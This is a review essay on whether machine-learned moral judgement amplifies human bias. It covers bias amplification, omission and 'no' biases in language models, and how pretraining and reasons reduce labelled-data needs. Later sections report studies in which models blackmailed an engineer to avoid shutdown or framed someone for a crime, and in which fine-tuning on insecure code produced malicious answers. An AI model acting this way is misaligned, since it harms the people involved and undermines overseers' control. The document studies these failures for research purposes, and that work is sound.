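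Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, extend the account to cases without a minority. They define amplification differently, by comparing a joint model trained on everyone with separate models trained for each group. If the separate models have errors of 4 for men and 6 for women, and the joint model has errors of 3 and 9, the gap grows from 2 to 6. That is a ratio of 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

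Using this definition, Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the error of a simplified, linear kind of network. They show that such a network can amplify bias when the groups follow somewhat different patterns, even if the groups are the same size and no misleading cue links group to answer. In one set of experiments, models with more weights than examples generally amplified bias, while those with fewer generally reduced it. Large models amplified it most when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

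Training one network on all groups can also help. In another experiment, the researchers coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green and gave false labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates, while a joint network had similar error rates for both because it could apply what it had learned from the cleaner red labels to the green digits. A joint network might likewise help with a group whose conduct raters judge inconsistently, if the same standards apply to that group as to the others.

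*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) uses a third definition, which involves no groups. It compares how often a model predicts a label with how often that label is the true one. Simple models trained by gradient descent on too few examples give too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. If more of these features point to one label, the model predicts that label too often, even if both labels are equally common in the data.

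These definitions can lead to conflicting advice. Hall and colleagues found that amplification mostly fell as training went on, but in Subramonian and colleagues' formulas, amplification grows with training time for large models. The claim that training amplifies bias is too vague to test until someone specifies what is being compared with what.

### Feedback loops

The effects described so far come from training a model once. A model's outputs can also become training data for later models, as when people post machine-labelled pictures online and a company collects them to train its next model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this in *Data Feedback Loops* by repeatedly retraining models on a growing mixture of human and machine labels.

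They used the same activity pictures as Zhao and colleagues and selected activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, with an average of 70%. The first model, trained only on 20,000 human-labelled pictures, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. Each round then added 5,000 pictures, 80% of them labelled by the latest model. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time, or 95% when the model labelled only half of the new pictures. For activities with mostly men, the predictions became more male in the same way.

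The first round of training, before any feedback, produced 20 points of the 27-point rise. The feedback loop contributed the other 7 and, perhaps more importantly, added the error to the data, where later designers could mistake it for human opinion.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose each round adds *m* human-labelled and *k* model-labelled examples, and a trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Total amplification then stays below

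((*m* + *k*)/*m*)δ,

however many rounds there are. With 80% model labels, the limit is 5δ. For the activity pictures, δ was about 20 points, so the limit was 100 points and ruled out nothing. In another experiment, half the pictures were of dogs, and the first model's predictions were almost as balanced as the data. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by just 0.8 points.

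Taori and Hashimoto found a similar contrast between sampling and picking the most likely output in small language models. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences and then learn partly from its own completions. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely completion.

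People can also adopt a model's bias. In a later stage of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, new participants judged each array before seeing the biased network's answer to it. Their initial judgments were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. The bias didn't grow when people learned from other people instead. This could be a problem for designers who, like Delphi+'s, ask people to check a machine's moral verdicts, because the checkers might gradually adopt the machine's bias.

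### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies reduce amplification with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their models' predictions as a batch, so that the proportion of men for each activity stayed within 5 points of the training data where possible. On test pictures, this cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects. Wang and Russakovsky's change of cut-off worked better on the object pictures. But a batch adjustment needs many cases at once, which is awkward for a machine that has to decide immediately about a single bus passenger.

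Sampling avoids the amplification in the 70/30 example but lowers accuracy from 70% to 58%. A machine that samples would also condemn one person and excuse another for the same act, which seems unfair. A machine that only gives advice could report the 70% and leave the decision to someone else.

Taori and Hashimoto overtrained GPT-2 so that it would memorise its examples and behave like a sampler. The average number of quotation marks after the last round fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599.

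Hall and colleagues recommend considering both amplification and accuracy when choosing the network's size, weight decay and training time. The two goals conflicted slightly in their tests, since the weight decay that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy. Designers also need to know which group each example belongs to. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, that image datasets often lack this information or contain only an annotator's guess.

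More recent results are mixed. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) reports 54.9% accuracy without its remedy, 54.5% with the remedy early in training, and 48% after further training. Always guessing the most common level of engagement would have scored 49%. The paper calls these results inconclusive, partly because the data were so skewed. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a network that also learned to predict the patient's sex became less biased when trained on equal numbers of men and women. When 95% of the patients were men, and the remedy was most needed, the bias persisted because the network had seen too few women to learn the difference.

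### From pictures to moral judgements

Amplification is common in these experiments, but it depends on things designers can partly control, such as how a program turns probabilities into verdicts and how long training lasts. The third premise is too strong if it means that training always amplifies bias, but it is reasonable as a warning that training may well amplify bias if designers don't check for it.

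Most of the evidence comes from pictures, but a few studies examine other data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines software that scores school answers written by pupils who are still learning English. It shows that amplification arises when a model gives too many high scores to native speakers' answers and too many low scores to learners' answers. It predicts this pattern when the training data contain few learners' answers, and proposes adding examples to correct the imbalance. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate human biases, so cleaner data alone won't be enough.

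Evidence on predicting crime is harder to reconcile. COMPAS is software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a simple statistical model on a well-known COMPAS dataset. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The paper infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies bias by at least as much. But Wang and Russakovsky had measured COMPAS's own predictions and found almost no amplification at nearly any cut-off. The inference therefore looks doubtful, though the two studies used different measures.

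Wang and Russakovsky didn't conclude that COMPAS was fair, because at every realistic cut-off the share of people wrongly labelled high-risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared. A model that matches biased data perfectly can still treat people unjustly. For machine ethics, the third premise's claim that models copy bias is therefore harder to answer than its claim that they exaggerate it.

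It is also unclear what to measure moral bias against. There is no agreed record of which acts are wrong, as there can be of which pictures show a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same answers, amplification was 0.137 measured against equal use of "he" and "she", and −0.125 measured against American employment statistics. With moral judgements, the obvious baseline is the raters who supplied the labels. Delphi's raters were mostly educated white Americans, so a network could show no amplification relative to them and still be far more skewed than the people whose conduct it judges.

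## Do language models amplify human bias in moral decisions?

Researchers can test whether language models amplify human bias in moral decisions by giving people and models the same dilemmas and using the people's answers as the baseline. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies that did this. The models exaggerated one well-known human bias and had another that people hardly show.

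The well-known one is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action worse than an equally harmful failure to act. For example, a parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of death, even though the disease is more dangerous. The other is a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question proposes.

### What the four studies found

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In those thirteen, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a rule.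 Applying strict rules would favour inaction only when acting breaks one, so the models weren't just doing that.

The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than people, but this may partly be omission bias again. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required doing nothing.

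The preregistered Study 2 compared the models with 474 people on reworded dilemmas. The models again showed omission bias, and most also tended to answer "no", so their advice flipped with the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported 490 participants for this study and no such tendency to answer "no" in GPT-4o.

Study 3, also preregistered, gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. It found both biases in the models again. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, or about two to seven times the human gap.

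### One dilemma, four questions

404 Media illustrates the problem with the example of someone who is on an important call while their roommate is having a serious problem. A model that tends to answer "no" would advise the person to stay when asked "Do you leave the meeting to help?" but to leave when asked "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", even though the situation is the same.

Changing where the person starts distinguishes the two biases. The table shows how a model with only one of the biases, in extreme form, would answer.

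| Where the person is | Question | Always favours inaction | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | No (stays on the call) | No (stays on the call) |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes (stays on the call) | No (leaves to help) |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No (keeps helping) | No (keeps helping) |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | Yes (keeps helping) | No (joins the call) |

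A test that asks only about leaving can't separate the biases, because both models give the same answers.

Omission bias is the more defensible of the two biases. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so some preference for inaction could be a considered moral view. But it's hard to think of any moral view on which the right act depends on whether someone asks if they should leave or if they should stay.

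### Where the biases come from

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. Dolan describes three: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no", while the pretrained model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chat.

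This matters for the third premise, that training amplifies the bias in its examples. The pretrained model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which presumably contains plenty of omission bias, but it did not exaggerate that bias. Neither did Centaur, which is the closest of the three versions to what the bottom-up approach proposes. It was the only one fine-tuned on records of human decisions, though the experiments covered psychology in general. Study 4 therefore supports only an altered version of the premise, that the feedback designers use to make a chatbot agreeable introduces or enlarges a bias, which cleaning the original text wouldn't remove.

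Cheung and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate a mechanism, but a common way of training chatbots could produce one. Raters compare pairs of replies, and the designers fit a reward score *r* to their choices, so that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose raters prefer the more cautious of two replies 60% of the time. The two scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The designers then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. In the ideal solution, the odds of the cautious reply are the pretrained model's odds multiplied by e^(0.405/β). If the pretrained model was evenly split and β is 1, the chatbot gives the cautious reply 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives that reply 98% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among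 raters into a near-certainty, even when the pretrained model had no bias to amplify.

Study 4 is fairly weak evidence by itself because it covers only one family of models. Pretrained models are also worse at following instructions, and a model that answered partly at random would seem to have less bias of any kind.

The tendency to answer "no" is particularly hard to explain as exaggerated human behaviour, because survey researchers have long found that people tend to agree with whatever a question states. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency with questions about legal texts. In English, the models tended to answer "no" instead. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second of two named options, such as "valid" and "void", 37% of the time, but answered "no" 63% of the time when the question was rephrased as "Is this clause valid?" Braun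 found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun interprets the English results as a bias towards the word "no", but his counts for another wording suggest that the models leaned towards rejecting the statement, whether that meant answering "no" or "yes". A consistent model would answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it had chosen "valid". GPT-4o had chosen "valid" 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" too rarely. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models gave more negative judgements in two-option formats than on graded scales.

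### Do newer models still have these biases?

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other says that the friend is about to do it and asks whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

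| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

In every family, the larger model had the lower rate of omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, but it showed the opposite bias in 22.7% of the pairs, choosing to intervene in both versions. Prompts to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes also made models more likely to intervene.

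These rates have no human baseline, so they don't show whether the models were more biased than people. In every pair, answering "no" means doing nothing, so the score can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to answer "no".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined that tendency in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas, many of which Cheung and colleagues had also used. In an ordinary question, "yes" is a particular word, is often the first option, and affirms what the question proposes. Huang varied these separately by replacing "approve" with "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and using labels such as A and B in place of "yes" and "no". Across 1.35 million trials, every model showed some bias of this kind in every setting, but the type differed.

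On Huang's scale, −1 means always answering "no" and 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning mode off. Of this, −0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, scored −0.08 without reasoning and looked nearly unbiased. But when Huang used neutral labels, it showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that meant approving or opposing an act. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this bias in the ordinary format.

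Reasoning before answering reduced the overall bias of Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70 and that of Claude Opus 5 by 0.28. With maximum reasoning, every component of Opus 5's bias was small. Luna's overall score hardly changed, although its tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and some of the newest tend to answer "yes" instead.

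Huang also shows why the size of these biases depends on the choice of dilemmas. He fits the probability that a model endorses an act under two opposite wordings as

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

Here θ is the model's leaning for or against the act, which Huang measures separately with graded ratings. The wording shifts this leaning by *m*, and *s* sets how gradually the answer changes as the leaning changes. With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) endorses the act 66% of the time under one wording and 34% under the other. If it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 97% and 88%. The gap between wordings therefore falls from 32 points to about 8, even though *m* and *s* are unchanged.

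Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They chose their 218 pairs because prompts representing different moral theories produced conflicting answers to them. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these pairs, compared with about 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full collection. The formula also makes models harder to compare with people, because a model will look more biased on dilemmas that are close calls for it but clear to most people.

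Some comparisons have found a human bias in models without showing that the models exaggerate it. People are less willing to sacrifice someone to save others if they must push the victim themselves. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same effect.

### Preferences between groups of people

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested a different kind of bias, in which a person's appearance or group affects whether the model helps or harms them. They tested four closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five open ones, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. In two protective dilemmas, the model had to choose whom to drive home on a snowy night and whom to rescue from the sea. In two harmful ones, it had to choose whom to throw out of a falling hot-air balloon and whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed.

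The people in the dilemmas differed in one or two of seven attributes: age, gender, dress, colour, race, looks and disability. This gave 28 single attributes and pairs. Xu and colleagues tested each one 50 times in every dilemma, for a total of 5,600 trials per model and 50,400 across all models.

All nine models had preferences. Overall, they favoured people described as modestly dressed, black, good-looking or disabled. Open models favoured people described as African, black, disabled or androgynous more strongly than closed models did. Closed models tended to favour mainstream groups and reject androgynous people. Open models avoided choosing less often than closed models in the protective dilemmas, but much more often in the harmful ones.

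The order of the options could explain part of this. Xu and colleagues did not vary their prompts, and "modest", "black" and "good-looking" are each listed first in their group of attributes. So are the modestly dressed person and the eight-year-old, whom the models most often chose to hit in the car dilemma. If the prompts followed the same order, some of these apparent preferences may just be a tendency to pick the first option.

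Xu and colleagues didn't put the dilemmas to people, so their results show that the models are biased but not that they amplify human bias. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. It suggests that models may be amplifying this intuition from their training data, but says that its own data can't confirm this.

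### Do models flatten moral disagreement?

A model can agree with the majority on every dilemma and still misrepresent how divided people are. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models tended to have more uncompromising preferences than people, though the flaw that Oh and Demberg found in its dilemmas makes the size of this difference uncertain. A follow-up with 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that the judgements of closed models and larger open ones were fairly close to people's, but that updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer.

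Huang's formula gives a more recent indication. Across his models and settings, *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. If a model leans very slightly towards an act (θ = 0.1) and the wording has no effect, it endorses the act 53% of the time when *s* = 0.95 and 97% of the time when *s* = 0.03. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had the lowest *s*, and its biases from wording were also small. A very consistent model can therefore give nearly everyone the same answer to a question on which it is almost undecided.

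The models in Huang's study also ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar ways, with Gemini 3 Flash the clearest exception. A million people who asked a few popular chatbots about a hard choice would probably hear a much narrower range of opinions than if they asked their friends. The chatbots' answers may also favour particular cultures. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports research in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

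### From answers to conduct

How relevant these surveys are to a model's conduct depends on what the model does. Some companies use language models to approve or block requests, or to pass or fail another model's work. These models act by answering "yes" or "no", so a bias in the wording of their answers directly affects people.

Other uses are less like a survey. When Huang let models answer in their own words, they chose one course of action in 97.5% of replies, and these decisions agreed well with their graded ratings. So a model that gives written advice may be much less affected by the tendency to answer "no" than its yes-or-no answers suggest. Maier told Dolan that researchers don't yet know how much biased advice from models changes people's judgements, so its influence may also be small.

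The link between survey answers and behavior is weakest for a machine that has to act without being asked a question. In a survey, the model is given a moral choice and a list of options. A machine looking after a bus has to detect that a passenger needs help. If it doesn't, it will do nothing, even if it shows no omission bias in surveys. The survey dilemmas are also well known, so models may have been trained on discussions of them.

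Experiments in which models make choices with payoffs come somewhat closer to showing how models act. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that weak cues that slightly shifted people's choices had larger effects on models, sometimes improving the outcome and sometimes making it worse. Recent reasoning models were only sometimes as resistant to these cues as people were. These choices weren't moral ones, though. A more direct test would give a model control of a simulated bus, have a passenger collapse without pointing it out, and compare the model's actions with its survey answer about the same case.

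## Does pretraining remove the need for so many labelled examples?

T5, GPT-3 and Claude had all processed an enormous amount of text before anyone fine-tuned or tested them on moral judgements. Machine-learning researchers' main reply to the second premise is that a model pretrained this way already represents concepts such as need, harm and rudeness, because they help it predict what people write. Labelled examples then only have to teach the model which concepts to apply, which takes far fewer examples than learning the concepts from scratch.

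### Narrowing the rules

Pretraining might reduce the need for labelled examples by narrowing the hypothesis space, perhaps with a better assumption than the designers could supply themselves. In the bus-ride example, they assumed a weighted sum, which cut the PAC bound from 72.7 million examples to 11,400.

A network can better predict the next words of a story about a passenger who is about to faint if some of its internal numbers track how ill she is. Tracking who got hurt, who promised what and who acted on purpose likewise helps it predict the text of novels, advice columns and court reports. Fine-tuning may then need only a small change to the weights to connect "she is ill" with "wrong to stay seated". It would need a much larger change to connect the verdict to something that was never useful for predicting text, such as whether her surname has an even number of letters. Because fine-tuning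 changes the pretrained weights gradually, it will usually find the rule about illness first.

Suppose that after pretraining, the model can still easily learn any of 1,000 rules. For at most 1% error with 95% confidence, the bound is 100 × (ln 1,000 + ln 20), or about 990 examples. With ten rules, it is 530. Even with one rule, it is 300, because the designers would need that many random rides to confirm that the rule is good enough. So pretraining can reduce the part of the requirement that comes from the number of rules, but not the part that comes from the accuracy the designers want.

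This calculation assumes that a good rule is among the 1,000. If pretraining has biased the network towards a bad rule, the labels have to overcome that bias, and the designers could need more of them than if they had started from random weights.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea of narrowing into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

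C(*T*_δ) = min {length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ}.

C(*T*_δ | θ) is the same minimum length when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The difference between the two minimums is how much information about the task the model already contains. Nobody can compute these minimums exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, such as one that fine-tunes the model on a compressed set of examples. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

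A 151-kilobyte program is tiny next to a model that takes up gigabytes, but its size doesn't guarantee that a few labels will be enough. It is 1.2 million bits long, so it is one of about 2^1,200,000 possible programs, and the PAC bound for that many rules is 83 million examples. More seriously for the reply, models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to do well, and further training then cut the length by several orders of magnitude. Pretraining may therefore put the knowledge into a model without making it easy to get out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test moral judgement, so we don't know how much of it pretraining supplies in this sense.

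### How few examples have been enough?

The smallest labelled sets are examples in a prompt, which don't change the model's weights. Three such examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on the Norm Bank by 15 percentage points. They can't have taught it much about right and wrong, but they probably showed it what kind of question it was answering and what form the answer should take, which is what the pretraining reply predicts.

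Early chatbots needed much more human work. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good answers to prompts and to rank the model's own answers. These answers and rankings covered tens of thousands of prompts.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites where people answer questions or post how-to guides. Human judges compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They usually preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's, but rated LIMA's equal or better 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining,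 while later training teaches it what style of answer to give.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests. It still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though the margin of error is about 14 points. Of the ten prompts with malicious intent, it responded safely to six. Thirteen examples seem to have been enough for LIMA to refuse many openly harmful requests, but it did worse when the malice was implicit, and recognising a harmful request that looks innocent is much closer to moral judgement.

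In separate tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while adding examples of the same kind did little. This fits the Norm Bank experiments, where the model also learned more per example from a varied set.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives a reason not to take the hypothesis too literally. It compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The specialised training worked far better. If fine-tuning taught only style, the subject of the examples shouldn't have mattered so much. A thousand well-written answers about subjects like cooking and programming therefore probably won't give a model good moral judgement.

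### Training from written principles

Designers can reduce the number of human labels further by having models produce them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the designers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the designers use its choices as the reward for further training. People did not label answers as harmful or harmless, although the original version still used human comparisons for helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up found that even one short principle, "do what's best for humanity", partly generalised beyond a handwritten list of problems.

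Deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. Here too, people write the policy, but one model generates the training examples with the policy in its prompt, and another scores them against the policy.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models, without human-annotated data, to apply principles supplied only at inference time. On principles not used in training, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against models that simply had the principles in their instructions. The advantage carried over to medical and financial principles. But such comparisons only show which answer was better, so both answers could have applied the principle badly.

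These methods bring back part of the top-down approach, but the designer no longer has to define who needs a seat on the bus. A pretrained model can apply the phrase "someone who needs a seat" without a definition because it has processed so many uses of those words. The principle can stay vague as long as the model interprets it much as the people who wrote it would.

### Are reasons worth more than demonstrations?

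A network trained on verdicts alone never uses the raters' reasons, but a language model trained on written explanations learns to predict the reasons as part of the text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference training on explanations makes.

The researchers were trying to fix a failure Anthropic had found in its own and other companies' models. In a fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In two other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios with similar opportunities to misbehave and fine-tuned the model on examples of declining them.

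| Added training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model resisted temptation in every answer in the second and third rows. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better set by adding instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, then removed those instructions before training. Cutting every set to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference in outcome.

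The last row matters most for the data-requirement argument. In that set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the test. They worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of its conduct, whereas training on near-copies of the test mostly improved the test score.

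The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

Including reasons with the answers could also remove the need for many labels in the bus example. An answer explaining that an elderly woman can't stand safely on a moving bus shows that her need matters, rather than her walking stick. The designers then don't have to find as many passengers who carry a stick but don't need a seat, or who need a seat but don't carry a stick.

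Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, created a case in which the demonstrations fit more than one rule. They wanted a model to learn to value affordable things, but demonstrated only preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, which also fit a preference for American things. They first trained one copy of the model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese examples. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

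The same method worked on a more serious problem. The researchers wrote principles about accepting replacement, trained two open models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing these principles, and then fine-tuned them on short conversations. In tests like the blackmail scenario, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

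With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same level. But the second model did nearly as well without the documents when it trained on up to 80,000 conversations with written-out reasoning. At least on this test, more conversations could eventually make up for not having the documents' explanations.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding five bare rules, by explaining the values behind them or by adding more detailed subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour. In one model, the reasoning twisted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

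Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and both rely heavily on a few fictional scenarios. They show that a model can need far fewer demonstrations when it also learns the reasons for them, but not that it then acts because of those reasons. Text that discusses ethics carefully may also make a model more cautious in general.

### When bad examples spread

If a few examples can select a broad pattern of good behaviour, they might also select a bad one. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

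In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. That would not be a frequent answer in examples about car maintenance, so the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks learn only the frequencies of their labelled examples.

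Wang and colleagues think that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters would have produced the examples. This could take only a few examples. If the initial odds of a malicious assistant against an honest one are 1 to 10,000, and the malicious one is ten times as likely to write insecure code, then each example of insecure code multiplies the odds by ten. The odds are even after four examples, and 10,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious one after eight.

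Another possibility is a careless assistant, which is just as likely as the malicious one to write insecure code and starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the honest one. The examples favour the careless and malicious assistants equally, so the careless one stays ten times as likely as the malicious one, however many examples there are. Whether the designers get the careless or the malicious one therefore depends on the starting odds, which pretraining set and nobody chose. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but the cheese experiment has the same structure.

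To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal numbers that had grown stronger after fine-tuning on bad examples. The most important one was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

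Later work suggests that the original result is real but less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs.

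The effect also appeared late in training. One of the two affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task after about 1,000 examples, before its other answers became measurably worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. Designers could often avoid the problem by stopping training early. But both affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size, so its absence from small models gives companies little reason to expect that large ones will avoid it.

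Early evidence suggests that designers may be able to foresee which way a small set of examples will push a model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Researchers still disagree about what causes the shift. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations: a hidden character that fine-tuning strengthens, the intention that the examples imply, and properties of the training process.

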